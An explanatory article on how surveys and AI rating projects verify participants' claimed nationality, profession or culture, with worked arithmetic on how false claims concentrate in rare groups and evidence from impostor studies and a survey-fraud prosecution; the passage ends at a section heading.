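# Verifying who survey respondents and AI raters say they are, and what unverified claims do to training and evaluation data

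## The claims made about respondents and raters, and who relies on them

Surveys, health studies and AI data projects often need particular kinds of people, such as nurses, Brazilians, people who have had cancer or people with engineering degrees. The people running these projects increasingly work online and may never meet their participants, so they usually learn a participant's nationality, job or training by asking. A claimed attribute is a characteristic supported only by the person's own statement. Published survey results depend on claimed attributes, as do many of the human judgements developers use to train and test AI models. Most of this work is paid, which gives some people a reason to claim attributes they lack.

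Suppose a company wants 200 nurses from the United Kingdom to grade its medical chatbot's answers. It advertises the task online, asks each applicant "Are you a nurse?" and "Are you from the UK?", and takes the first 200 who answer yes to both. The company hasn't checked either claim, but it will still describe the grades as the judgement of UK nurses, and anyone who uses the grades later will rely on that description.

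Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, surveyed 1,136 nurses in the United States about their use of generative AI. Carter recruited them through Centiment, a company that sells access to a pool of survey-takers, and nobody independently verified their licences or jobs. To exclude non-nurses, the study relied on a screener, meaning a question or test that decides whether a person may take part. Of 1,239 completed submissions, Carter excluded 61 because of the respondents' own answers. Of these respondents, 6 said they had no current US licence, 4 said they did not work as nurses and 51 said they had no part in direct patient care. This kind of screener admits anyone who gives qualifying answers, even if those answers are false.

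### Where participants come from

Centiment's pool is an opt-in panel, meaning its members signed themselves up to take surveys. Companies fill such panels through online advertising, self-enrolment and email lists, according to Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. The older method draws people at random from a population list and contacts them offline, so people who want to cheat can't volunteer. Opt-in samples can also pass through several companies. For one test survey of 11,114 American adults, Pew got its respondents from the firm CloudResearch, which had sourced them from a marketplace belonging to another firm, Cint. A researcher who gets a sample this way may know little about what the earlier companies did.

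Crowd-work platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's MTurk offer small paid tasks, and Prolific lets researchers filter workers by attributes already on file. *CuBEs* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in different cultural settings, used a crowd platform to find at least five raters "nationally or ethnically affiliated" with each of 12 cultures, and paid each rater the platform's standard rate for their locale. Under this system, two people can earn different amounts for the same task, which gives workers who notice the difference a motive to claim they are from a higher-paid locale.

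*Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* (Strickland, Ferketich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 articles on these threats and found that health researchers most often recruit respondents by advertising on social media. An open survey link reaches people whom no panel would reach, but anyone can respond. *Flagged for Fraud* (2025) describes a survey of ovarian cancer patients that drew 576 responses within seven hours, none of which the researchers could accept as genuine.

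AI developers often hire data vendors to recruit and manage workers. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, used a vendor to find people with engineering degrees and hands-on coding experience, as well as a second, less technical group. The paper reports that 56% of the workers were in India and 24% in Nigeria, and it lists the degrees they held. Such details pass from worker to vendor to author, and the reader usually can't tell whether anyone checked a document at any step.

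### Raters and trusted sets

A rater, or annotator, is a person who labels, ranks or grades material for an AI dataset or benchmark. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found 2,667 separate rating tasks. Researchers used raters to build datasets, measure how well humans do a task, and evaluate what models produce. The papers often reported the number of items and how raters were recruited, but they often left out the raters' language proficiency and social background, even though a rater's command of a language matters when the task is to judge a poem in it.

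A trusted set, also called a gold set, is a collection of items whose answers a project treats as correct and uses to train or grade models or to test other raters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes how one was made. Five AI models answered questions taken from German medical flashcards. The researchers selected 3,800 questions, each with its five answers, for physicians to rate, and ten raters all graded the same 200. The physicians' ratings and consensus labels were then used to judge nine other language models acting as graders, so a model that disagreed with the physicians was wrong by definition. If the raters in a project like this lacked medical training, a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with real doctors.

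Many people rely on such judgements. *Introducing HealthBench* describes a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI built with the help of 262 physicians across 60 countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat human doctors on a later version of the benchmark for clinical work, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. A hospital manager who reads that headline will assume that the people the model outperformed were doctors, and the comparison depends on that being true.

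### Five separate questions

When a project reports that it checked its participants, it may have checked any of several things:

1. Is this a human being and not a program?
2. Is this one person, or one of several accounts that the same person runs?
3. Is this the named person whose identity somebody checked?
4. Does the person have the claimed attribute?
5. Is the person competent at the task, and trying?

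Strickland and colleagues classify many of the same threats, separating bots, repeat participants, fraudulent participants who lie about themselves, and "satisficers", who rush through carelessly. Each of the usual defences targets only one or two of these. An attention check, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, catches careless people and some bots, but Strickland and colleagues report that it is ineffective against fraudulent participants. This is unsurprising, since someone who has lied to get a paid place has good reason to read the instructions.

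For the experiment in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 people who described themselves as registered nurses and 9 who described themselves as physicians, again through Centiment. The company looked for duplicates and automated responses, fingerprinted devices and computed a fraud score. These checks bear on whether each participant was human and took part only once, but nobody checked a licence, an employer or an official provider number. The participants read short patient cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI model, and decided whether to accept the advice. Of the 748 recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, participants accepted 374.

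The experiment can't show why the figure was half. Genuine nurses may well accept a wrong diagnosis that sounds plausible, and according to the paper, the task was not a test of independent diagnostic skill. People with no medical training might also accept it, and so might a licensed physician who wanted to finish and collect the fee. A licence check would have ruled out only the people with no training.

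The other claims on the list are also independent of one another. A test for whether respondents are human does not detect that one man is using four phones and four accounts. A woman may pass a passport check in January and hand her account to a cousin in March. Assurance that the person who passed the identity check is the person now doing the work is called account binding, and a passport check alone does not provide it. A real name doesn't guarantee honest answers either. In a Pew Research Center test survey, 12% of the people who agreed to give their name and address said yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, compared with 3% of those who declined. Saying yes to nearly everything is typical of bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and finish surveys only for the reward. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched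 a real voter record, though Pew notes that the details may have belonged to somebody else.

Having a claimed attribute doesn't guarantee competence at the task, and people without it may still be competent. A real cardiologist grading answers about skin rashes at the end of a shift may guess. A retired nurse whose registration has lapsed fails the question "Are you a registered nurse?" but may still grade answers about wound care better than most people who pass it. A correct answer is also weak evidence about who gave it, because impostors can be right too. Ching, Ani and colleagues (2025), in *A call for action on imposter participants*, warn that online participation lets impostors look up suitable answers during the interview.

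### What "from the UK" can mean

Even an honest applicant could have trouble with the chatbot company's two questions. "Are you from the UK?" could be asking about several different things. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) distinguishes country of birth, which hardly ever changes, from nationality, a legal status that a person can gain and can hold in more than one country. Usual residence is the country where somebody normally sleeps for most of the year, and national identity is the country a person feels attached to. These often coincide, but not always. In one ONS illustration, Imran was born in Pakistan, went to school in the UK, stayed to work and never applied for a British passport, but answers "British" when a survey asks for a nationality. In another, Lucy was born in Cyprus to British parents working there with the armed forces, and migration statistics based on birthplace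 count Lucy as non-UK-born. A person can also hold some countries' passports without ever having lived there.

If the company wants to know whether the chatbot's answers suit British hospitals, Imran is a better choice of grader than a British citizen who grew up and trained in Australia. For a legal question about voting rights, the citizen would be the better choice. Which attribute to check depends on what the judgement is for, and many projects never specify that purpose.

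In AI safety work the attribute that matters is often culture, which is harder to establish than any legal status. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied whether raters from different cultures disagree about which AI outputs are harmful. Among 1,062 candidate records, they found eight datasets that reported both demographic and geographic facts about the raters. None asked raters which culture they identified with, so they had to choose a stand-in. They preferred birthplace or country of longest residence to current residence, because a recent immigrant may not yet share local values. They also preferred birthplace to nationality, because a rater with several nationalities may report the one that earns the highest wages. Experiments on three of the datasets gave this ordering some further support, but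 it is still a rule about averages and would assign Imran to Pakistan.

Other projects set different requirements for who can represent a country. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) required raters to be native speakers of the local language, to have lived in the country for ten years and to have two native parents living there. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) required only five of the past 15 years in the target country, and most of its raters lived in English-speaking countries. A Canadian who had recently spent five years in Lyon could represent France in the second project but not the first. Speaking the language is also weak evidence that a rater comes from the country, since a French speaker may come from Dakar or Montreal.

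*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) combined several of these ideas. It selected raters by the nationality on file at Prolific, asked them which culture they knew best, required the two to match, and then told them to judge by the culture they grew up in. This check would exclude a Turkish citizen raised in Rotterdam who truthfully said they knew Dutch culture best. It also wouldn't catch someone who lied consistently, because raters supply both answers themselves.

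Familiarity with a place can still be a clue to residence. In *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* (2026), seven people in online focus groups for UK residents came under suspicion, partly because their answers showed little knowledge of British supermarkets and partly because their emails carried time stamps from other time zones. Not knowing the supermarkets would have been weak evidence on its own, because someone who moved to the UK last month may not know them.

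### What "nurse" can mean

The company's other question, "Are you a nurse?", is no safer, because UK law reserves the title "registered nurse" for people on the professional register but does not protect the word "nurse". The UK government's press release *Fake nurse crackdown to boost public safety* (May 2025) reports that, in a count covering 93% of National Health Service trusts, more than 8,000 people had "nurse" in their job title but no registered nursing qualification. Some of them were nursery nurses, who look after young children. Dental and veterinary nurses also use the word properly, so a dental nurse can truthfully answer yes and go on to grade advice about insulin. The government has promised to make misuse of the title a crime, but the Royal College of Nursing's *Campaign to protect the title 'nurse' moves closer to becoming law* (2026) reports that it was still collecting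 evidence on who should keep the title and had not yet published a draft law.

Asking for the registration itself would exclude the dental nurse and give the company a credential, meaning a degree, licence or registration that an institution has granted and can confirm. Expertise is the ability to do the task at hand. A credential is decent evidence of expertise in the subjects it covers, but weaker evidence of recent practice or of expertise in a neighbouring speciality. In Carter's sample, 15.9% of the nurses were managers or administrators, against 7.3% in a national workforce survey. They may all hold valid licences, but some may not have recently done the bedside work that a chatbot's users ask about. *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* (2026) recruited through national and provincial nursing organisations, which is more targeted than an open advertisement,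 but still acknowledges that it could not verify what its respondents knew.

### False claims, concealment and honest mistakes

A wrong entry in a participant's record is a false claim only if the participant stated an attribute they knew they lacked. A participant who gets to take part by making a false claim is an impostor. The usual motive is money, although *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* (Gray, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) also describes people who joined studies to sabotage them. Ching and colleagues' definition includes people who exaggerate their experience, such as a nurse with two years on a ward who claims ten because the task requires it. Impostors are distinct from bogus respondents, since an impostor may work with great care and a bogus respondent may really be a nurse.

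Concealment means withholding or disguising a true fact, such as one's location, a stigmatised condition or the use of an AI model to write the answers. It can be part of a fraud, as when a rater hides their location to claim a better-paid one, but often it isn't. The ONS notes that a few people may misstate their birthplace for fear of discrimination, and that people with two nationalities may declare only one. About half of Pew's respondents withheld their names and addresses, and they looked more honest than the rest. Ching and colleagues make a similar point about young people who keep their cameras off in interviews and refugees who have no identity documents to show. Treating every refusal as a sign of dishonesty would exclude many of the people researchers most need to hear from.

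People also make false claims by mistake, for example by ticking the wrong box. *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, by Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, examines a large American election survey that asked the same people in 2010 and 2012 whether they were citizens. Of those who said in 2010 that they were, 0.1% said in 2012 that they were not, which the paper attributes to this kind of error.

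Conflicting answers more often result from the wording of the questions than from lying. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) recruited 104 raters through Prolific, half of them for their lived experience of immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, and later asked all of them directly about such experience. Their later answers matched the screener for 97 raters. The other seven had entered as people without the experience and then reported having it. All seven were in the religion and gender groups, where the screener asked a narrower question than the later one, so they may have answered both truthfully.

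Gray and colleagues insist on distinguishing impostors from people who honestly but wrongly believe they qualify. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Replacing "Are you a nurse?" with "Are you on the Nursing and Midwifery Council's register?" will screen out nearly every honest dental nurse but hardly any impostors, who can just say yes again. Asking for the registration number would be harder for impostors to get past, at least if somebody looks it up. The two groups' grades may be impossible to tell apart, because an honest dental nurse may not know the right dose of insulin either.

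## Why false claims gather in rare groups

A study that recruits online usually pays only the people who qualify. Suppose the chatbot company offers UK nurses £30 for an hour of grading. A shop assistant who answers the screener truthfully earns nothing, but can see from the advertisement that claiming to be a UK nurse would qualify them for the money.

Payments to participants are mostly small, but they add up for somebody who takes part in many studies. Gray and colleagues mention $10 or $20 gift cards for an online survey and up to 100 Australian dollars for an interview. They also quote the slogans of recruitment websites, such as "Start earning money today by sharing your opinions", which offer little reason to take part except money. Other impostors sabotage studies. In a study of LGBTQ+ parents, impostors gave no meaningful answers, complained about the question on gender identity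 and wrote offensive comments.

### How people learn what to claim

Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on Amazon's MTurk and found that a substantial number of workers misstated their demographics or possessions to qualify. Some did so when the study stated its eligibility criterion. Others inferred the criterion after the same study had turned them away, or guessed it from experience with similar studies.

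In *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) describe workers who retook a three-question screener for their research on fast-food customers. Of the 1,754 workers who passed, 149 had made several attempts. Another 100 tried repeatedly but never found the right combination of answers. In two other studies, one open to smokers over 50 and the other to active athletes under 35, 17% of the worker IDs in the first also appeared in the second.

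Workers also tell each other how to pass screening questions. On a forum for MTurk workers, Sharpe Wessling and colleagues found a post that read "Must be in a romantic relationship to pass screener." Forum users can also discourage cheating. When the researchers offered 736 workers a $1 bonus for guessing the number of gumballs in a jar, someone posted the answer, other users criticised the post, and a moderator removed it within minutes. Only 3.8% of the workers gave the right number.

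Chandler and Paolacci showed that hiding the criterion among other questions reduces lying. It doesn't eliminate lying, because a worker who sees a list of 20 products can claim to own all of them. Workers also resent spending unpaid time on a screener only to learn that they don't qualify, so researchers who want to treat them fairly have a reason to state the criterion in advance.

### The valid share

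When a study recruits members of a rare group, a small rate of lying among everyone else is enough to fill the study with impostors.

Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of people entering the screener who truly have the attribute. Let h be the share of those people who say they have it, and f the share of everyone else who claim it falsely. If N people enter, the study accepts πhN true holders and (1 − π)fN others. The valid share v, which is the fraction of accepted people who really have the attribute, is therefore

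v = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 10,000 people answer the chatbot company's advertisement and 1% of them are UK nurses. All 100 nurses say they are nurses (h = 1), and 198 (2%) of the other 9,900 people falsely claim to be. The company accepts 298 people, of whom 100 are nurses, so v is about 34%. Although 98% of the applicants told the truth, about two thirds of the accepted raters are impostors. Chandler and Paolacci's subtitle describes the same situation, in which most prescreening responses are honest but most study participants are impostors.

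Dividing true holders by impostors gives another way to write the relationship:

true holders per impostor = π / (1 − π) × h / f

With π at 1% and h at 1, the company would need f to be about 0.11%, or one false claim for every 900 or so non-nurses, to get nine nurses for every non-nurse in its sample. Honest mistakes also count towards f. Even if nobody lies, when one non-holder in a thousand clicks the wrong box, a study seeking an attribute that one person in a thousand has will get a sample in which about half the people lack it.

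The base rate here is the share among people who enter the screener, which may be very different from the share in the population. An advertisement in a nursing association's newsletter may reach almost only nurses. If the company posts the same link on social media, π could drop from 90% to 1%, and v would drop too, even if people were no more dishonest than before.

### What impostors do to an estimate

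Now suppose the company asks its raters whether they agree that a chatbot should advise patients on insulin doses. If 10% of true nurses agree and 50% of impostors do, the result is a weighted average of the two:

reported agreement = v × 10% + (1 − v) × 50%

With v at 34%, the company will report that about 37% of UK nurses agree, nearly four times the true figure. The table below uses the same rates of lying and agreement and changes only the base rate.

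| Base rate (π) | True holders accepted, of 10,000 entrants | Impostors accepted | Valid share (v) | Reported agreement (true figure 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% | 11% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% | 16% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% | 48% |

In the bottom row, almost all the respondents are impostors. A bigger sample wouldn't help. The usual margin of error for 298 people puts the company's figure between about 31% and 42%, and recruiting 30,000 people the same way would only narrow that range around the wrong number.

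The error equals (1 − v) times the difference between impostors' answers and true holders' answers. If the two groups answer alike, the estimate is right however many impostors there are. So a researcher needs to know both how many impostors took part and how they answered.

### Five studies with a known starting point

Researchers can rarely count impostors, because they don't know the truth about their participants. To get round this, Sharpe Wessling and colleagues first gave 1,108 US workers on MTurk eight surveys that mixed questions about age, religion, pets and sports equipment with many others. No answer led to extra work, so the workers had nothing to gain by lying. Later the researchers invited the same workers to new paid studies, each open only to people with a particular attribute. They counted as an impostor anyone who changed an earlier answer in a way that got them in.

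Some people might have bought a kayak in the meantime or answered carelessly. So for four of the five studies, the researchers also ran a version that asked the same question but admitted everyone.

| Requirement | Panel members who had it at first | Impostors among paid participants | Changed answers when nothing depended on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | not tested |
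| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | not tested |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Is 50 or older | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Was raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Is female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

The last column is good evidence that most of the changed answers were lies. None of 154 workers changed their stated gender when it made no difference to their pay, but a quarter of the paid participants in the women-only version had earlier said they were men. CloudResearch reports that 44% of the people who entered a task advertised "for men only" had previously and consistently said they were female.

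The formula helps separate rarity from willingness to lie. Working backwards from the kayak study's figures, a panel member without a kayak was about 37% as likely to enter the sample as one who owned a kayak. For "a dog or a cat" the figure is about 74%. People were therefore much readier to lie about having a pet than about owning a kayak, but the pet study still had the smallest share of impostors of the six, because 70% of the panel qualified honestly. Only 13% of the panel were 50 or older, but younger members were just 11% as likely to enter the study of that age group as older ones, which kept the share of impostors down to 43%. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues suggest that people lie less readily about stable demographic facts than about possessions, because claims about possessions are harder to disprove. These results fit that explanation, though six comparisons on different topics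 can't establish it.

The paper also states that deceit occurred among 49% to 89% of those in a position to lie. The 89% is the share of impostors in the kayak sample divided by the share of the panel without a kayak, not the proportion of people without kayaks who lied. Roughly 930 panel members had said they owned no kayak, and about 121 of them, or 13%, lied to get into the sample. The rest either ignored the invitation or didn't make the claim.

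These were American workers on one platform nearly a decade ago, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The pattern should still appear, because it follows from arithmetic and from an incentive that most paid studies share.

### How impostors answered

On many questions, the impostors' answers matched everyone else's. Where they differed, they did so in several directions.

The study for people aged 50 and over asked participants to choose between three fibre supplements or "none". Among genuine participants, 25% chose "none", compared with 8% of impostors, whose average age was 33. The impostors also claimed to take vitamins more often. In the pet-food studies, 90% of impostors said they bought a national brand of dog food, compared with 82% of other participants. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues think impostors may avoid "none" because they want to seem knowledgeable. A company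 that relied on these surveys would overestimate demand for its products.

The women-only study asked participants to choose between phone cases. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature added to or took away from a case's appeal. Women slightly preferred black to pink, which scored −0.53 relative to black. Men taking part openly as men strongly preferred black, with pink at −8.72. Men posing as women preferred pink, at +1.85. They seem to have answered as they imagined women would.

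Participants in the Catholic study read a remark by Pope Francis that a person who thinks only of building walls is not Christian, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. People raised Catholic averaged 3.93, and impostors averaged 3.38. Here the impostors may have given their own opinions, since it's hard to guess what a typical Catholic thinks of the Pope's politics.

The paper concentrates on questions where the groups differed significantly, and the phone-case comparison includes only 35 impostors, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The bigger problem is that the error might raise the result on one question and lower it on the next, which is harder for a researcher to adjust for than consistent exaggeration.

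The impostors were also good workers by the usual measures. In the phone-case study, none of them failed the attention check, while 4.7% of genuine participants did, so dropping everyone who failed would have removed only real women. The impostors took 5.6 minutes on average, compared with 5.7 for the others, and the two groups had nearly the same approval ratings from past jobs.

Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend using their experimental design routinely. A researcher first pays everyone a small sum for a short survey that places the screening question among many others, and later invites only those who gave the qualifying answer. This removes the motive to lie as long as participants don't know what the first survey is for. Workers regain that motive if they learn that claiming a profession on their profile brings better-paid invitations, and people who lie consistently still pass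 the screening.

### Claims to be young or Hispanic

Even surveys open to the general public can have the same problem, because pollsters still sort people by what they say about themselves. Anyone who ticks "under 30" counts as a young adult.

In December 2023, an opt-in poll led to reports that one in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth. For *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter (2024) asked five questions from that poll, with the same wording and format, in a January 2024 survey of 5,140 US adults from a Pew Research Center panel recruited by drawing home addresses at random. They concluded that the opt-in poll may have misled the public and warned that such polls can be especially unreliable about young and Hispanic adults.

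A few bogus respondents can produce a figure like one in five. A poll of 1,500 people might include 225 genuine adults under 30 and 75 bogus respondents who agree with every statement. The bogus respondents are only 5% of the sample, but if they all say they are under 30, perhaps because they expect pollsters to be short of young people, they make up a quarter of the "young adults". The poll will then show 25% of young adults agreeing with a statement even if none of the genuine ones do.

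### How common impostors are in health research

Health researchers often recruit narrow groups through social media, so they have reason to expect that only a small share of responses will be valid. *Identifying and counteracting fraudulent responses in online recruitment for health research* (Comachio, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies that described how they dealt with fraud. Eighteen reported fraud, and those studies excluded between 3% and 94% of their participants.

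The range is this wide partly because the studies counted different things. Pozzar and colleagues, who reported the highest share, excluded 256 of 271 participants for signs of automation, duplicated or odd written answers, and inattention. Wilkerson and colleagues excluded 19% by looking for repeated internet addresses, email addresses and personal details. Such checks can also catch someone who has the condition but fills in the survey three times for three gift cards, which is cheating but doesn't make them an impostor. Stuart and Moore deliberately offered no payment and still removed 168 of 704 entries, but for being incomplete or inconsistent, and honest people also produce such entries. The review's figures therefore describe suspicious entries of all kinds, and the share of impostors among them is unknown.

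The studies also divided by different totals. The 3% at the bottom of the range comes from Guest and colleagues, who excluded 493 of the 13,931 people they screened. Only 3,253 people remained as valid participants. The figure would be 13% if the total were those 3,253 plus the 493 excluded.

How participants were recruited also made a large difference. In Hammond (2022), 59% of the community sample failed the checks (114 of 276 entries were valid), compared with 13% of the panel sample (1,065 of 1,227 were valid). Harden, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research*, describe a similar pattern at a smaller scale. They sought Black, Latino and American Indian people aged 45 to 74 who were due for bowel cancer screening, and offered them $50 to join a focus group. Their Los Angeles team got a sudden surge of replies through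 social media, many from phone numbers outside the area, and received fewer after it stopped posting the link on social media.

The review's range may be too high for health research in general, because the review included only studies whose papers discussed fraud, and researchers are more likely to write about fraud after a bad experience. The range may also be too low, because researchers can exclude only the impostors they detect, and those who answer carefully may never be detected. Gray and colleagues could not find a study in any discipline that estimates how common impostors are overall.

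### When the supplier invents the participants

The company that supplies participants may have a stronger motive to allow false claims than the individuals who lie to collect a fee. If a client orders 300 young adults with cancer and the supplier can find only 60, it can admit the shortfall and lose most of its payment, or it can recruit 240 people who will falsely say they qualify. In the second case, the client gets a full sample in which only 20% of the participants are young adults with cancer.

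*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, 2025) describes charges over a scheme of this kind at two American market research firms, Op4G and Slice. According to the indictment, senior leaders at Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating survey data. They and others recruited people they called "ants" to take surveys for a nominal fee while pretending to be ordinary panel members. The ants received instructions on how to answer screeners, how long to spend on each survey and how to use a virtual private network (VPN) to make their computers appear to be somewhere else. For coached participants like these, f is close to 1, and the supplier can recruit as many as it needs.

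Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the scheme began because some projects' requirements were hard to fill. Staff often mixed real responses with invented ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". Mixing makes detection harder because a client who checks a few responses may happen to pick real ones. In *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026), the prosecutors say the firms billed over $10 million for tainted work and that false data generated about 90% of the firms' revenue in more recent years. That doesn't mean 90% of the responses were false, because tainted work often included real responses too.

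Three defendants had pleaded guilty by March 2026, with sentencing scheduled for May and June. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026) reported a fourth guilty plea in August. The charges against the other four defendants are allegations. According to Research Live's *Insights Association suspends memberships over survey fraud charges*, the Insights Association, the industry's trade body, suspended Slice and another company connected with the case only after learning of the indictment. Clients who had taken membership as a sign of quality would therefore have had no warning.

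The firms' clients included hospitals and universities. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a survey on mindfulness and was about to publish the results when he learned of the charges. An FBI agent told him that some of the data were genuine but that nobody could tell how much. His team collected the data again, and the main findings held up, with slightly different numbers. Victorson can't know whether that is because few of the original responses were false or because the false ones resembled real ones.

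In June 2026 a journal retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers had asked for the retraction because they no longer trusted their conclusions, though they couldn't show that their data were false. Two months earlier, Gray and colleagues had reported that they could find no study retracted because of impostors.

### When people hide the attribute

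In the worked example, every nurse reports being a nurse. That assumption is reasonable for nurses, but many people who have had depression, or who are gay, will not tell a website run by strangers, and a smoker may hide the habit to join a paid study for non-smokers. Concealment for any reason brings h below 1.

Concealment lowers the valid share even if false claims don't increase. In the earlier case, the base rate was 1% and 2% of everyone else made false claims. If half of the true holders keep quiet, the study accepts 50 true holders and the same 198 impostors, so v drops from 34% to 20%. Reported agreement in the example rises from 37% to 42%.

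A survey can also get the size of a group right while misidentifying many of its members. If half of a 1% group don't say they belong and 0.5% of everyone else falsely say they do, about 1% of the sample will claim membership. That total is correct, but about half of the claims are false. A researcher who compared the total with census figures would not detect the error.

The people who come forward may also differ from those who don't. Suppose an AI company wants gay raters to judge whether a chatbot's jokes are offensive. Someone who is open about being gay may have had quite different experiences from someone who tells nobody, and the company will hear only from the first. Removing every impostor would bring v to 100% but would not solve this problem.

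Researchers can estimate how many people are hiding an attribute without making anyone reveal it. In a list experiment, participants see several statements and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. A randomly chosen half see one extra statement, such as "I am gay". If their average count is 0.08 higher than the other half's, about 8% of people are probably gay, and the researcher can compare that with the share who say so when asked directly. *Characterizing Misreporters*, a study registered in 2025, uses this design to measure misreporting about LGBTQ identity and mental health. The method works only for groups, so it could show the AI company that many gay raters don't disclose that they are gay, but not which raters they are.

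## Testing a claim with questions

The chatbot company has 298 people who say they are UK nurses, and 100 of them are telling the truth. Before it asks anyone for documents, it can ask more questions, which cost little and let people stay anonymous. But the answers still come from the participants, so a question helps only if impostors can't give, or don't think to give, the answer a genuine nurse would.

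### What a check is worth

Suppose the company asks about a routine task on a hospital ward. If 95% of the genuine nurses and 20% of the impostors answer correctly, 95 nurses and about 40 impostors will pass. Genuine nurses will then make up about 71% of the group, up from 34%.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a check helps. It is the pass rate among genuine holders divided by the pass rate among impostors, which here is 95 / 20 = 4.75. The company can use it to work out the new mix of people:

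genuine holders per impostor after the check = genuine holders per impostor before × likelihood ratio

The company started with about 0.5 nurses per impostor (100 to 198) and now has about 2.4, or a valid share of 71%. A question that nurses and impostors pass equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the valid share unchanged. Raising that share from 34% to 90% with one question would take a ratio of about 18, so if 95% of nurses passed, only about 5% of impostors could.

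The chance that someone who fails the question is an impostor depends on the share of impostors among the respondents. In this example, 5 nurses and about 158 impostors fail, so someone who fails is almost certainly an impostor. If the company had recruited through a nursing association and got 5,000 nurses and 100 impostors, 250 nurses and 80 impostors would fail the same question, and about three quarters of the people rejected would be real nurses.

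Both pass rates are hard to measure. To measure the rate among genuine nurses, the company needs people whose registration it has confirmed in some other way. Trying the question on ordinary members of the public isn't enough to measure the rate among impostors, who want the money and will make more effort to find the answer.

### Hiding the criterion

Preventing false claims is better than detecting them, and researchers can prevent many by not revealing which answer qualifies people for a study. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes a randomised experiment on the effect of revealing the criterion. When nothing depended on the answer, 52.2% of respondents reported a recent flu shot, compared with 62% to 63% of those told that a paid study would take only people with a recent shot, and 42% to 47% of those told it would take only people without one.

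The groups differed only in the criterion and the payment, so the gaps between them measure lying. About 48% of respondents had no recent shot, and an extra 11% of respondents claimed one when the study offered $5, so nearly a quarter of those with a reason to lie did so. Offering $20 instead of $5 made no clear difference. If people lied about being nurses as readily, the chatbot company's advertisement would have brought in about 2,300 impostors along with its 100 nurses. In an account for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers describe the sample as nationally representative, so the lying isn't limited to people who take surveys for a living. They found no evidence that lying about eligibility affected answers to later questions.

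Hydock (2017), in *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, compared stating an eligibility criterion openly with hiding it on MTurk. One advertisement offered 50 cents for a survey headed "WOMEN ONLY". A later one offered 10 cents for 12 short questions in random order, on topics such as income, religion, voting and gender, and everyone who answered "female" was sent on to the same 50-cent survey. Hydock then looked the participants up in a database of about 45,000 workers who had described themselves in earlier studies.

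| Requirement | Participants with a conflicting earlier answer, criterion stated | Participants with a conflicting earlier answer, criterion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 31 of 240 (12.9%) | 4 of 208 (1.9%) |
| Over 35 | 13 of 124 (10.5%) | 0 of 138 |

About 1% of the workers' answers on age or gender changed between surveys anyway, so hiding the criterion left little lying to find. The comparison is imperfect because Hydock ran the versions one after the other, and each may have attracted different people.

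Some of the ineligible people who entered the openly advertised studies were honest about their sex or age. Nine of the 31 men in the women-only survey said at the end that they were men, and eight of the 13 younger people in the other study gave their real age. These 17 had either missed the notice or ignored it. A plain question at the start would have removed them, but not the other five younger people, who lied about their age.

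Hiding the criterion costs more when the attribute is rare. In the age study, 700 people took the 10-cent test and 193 went on, or about 36 cents for each participant found. At the same price per test, finding each person with an attribute that 1% of people have would cost $10. Researchers can avoid this cost by not paying for the test, but more than 99% of the 314 workers in Hydock's pilot survey thought unpaid screening was unfair.

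The chatbot company could hide its criterion by asking applicants to choose their main job from a list of 15 health jobs. Since they can choose only one, they can't improve their chances by ticking everything. The list also helps honest people, because a dental nurse who would have answered yes to "Are you a nurse?" can now choose "dental nurse". But it may exclude a registered nurse who mostly teaches and chooses "lecturer", and it still admits anyone who guesses that the company is looking for nurses, which isn't hard if the advertisement mentions a medical chatbot.

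### Asking the same thing twice

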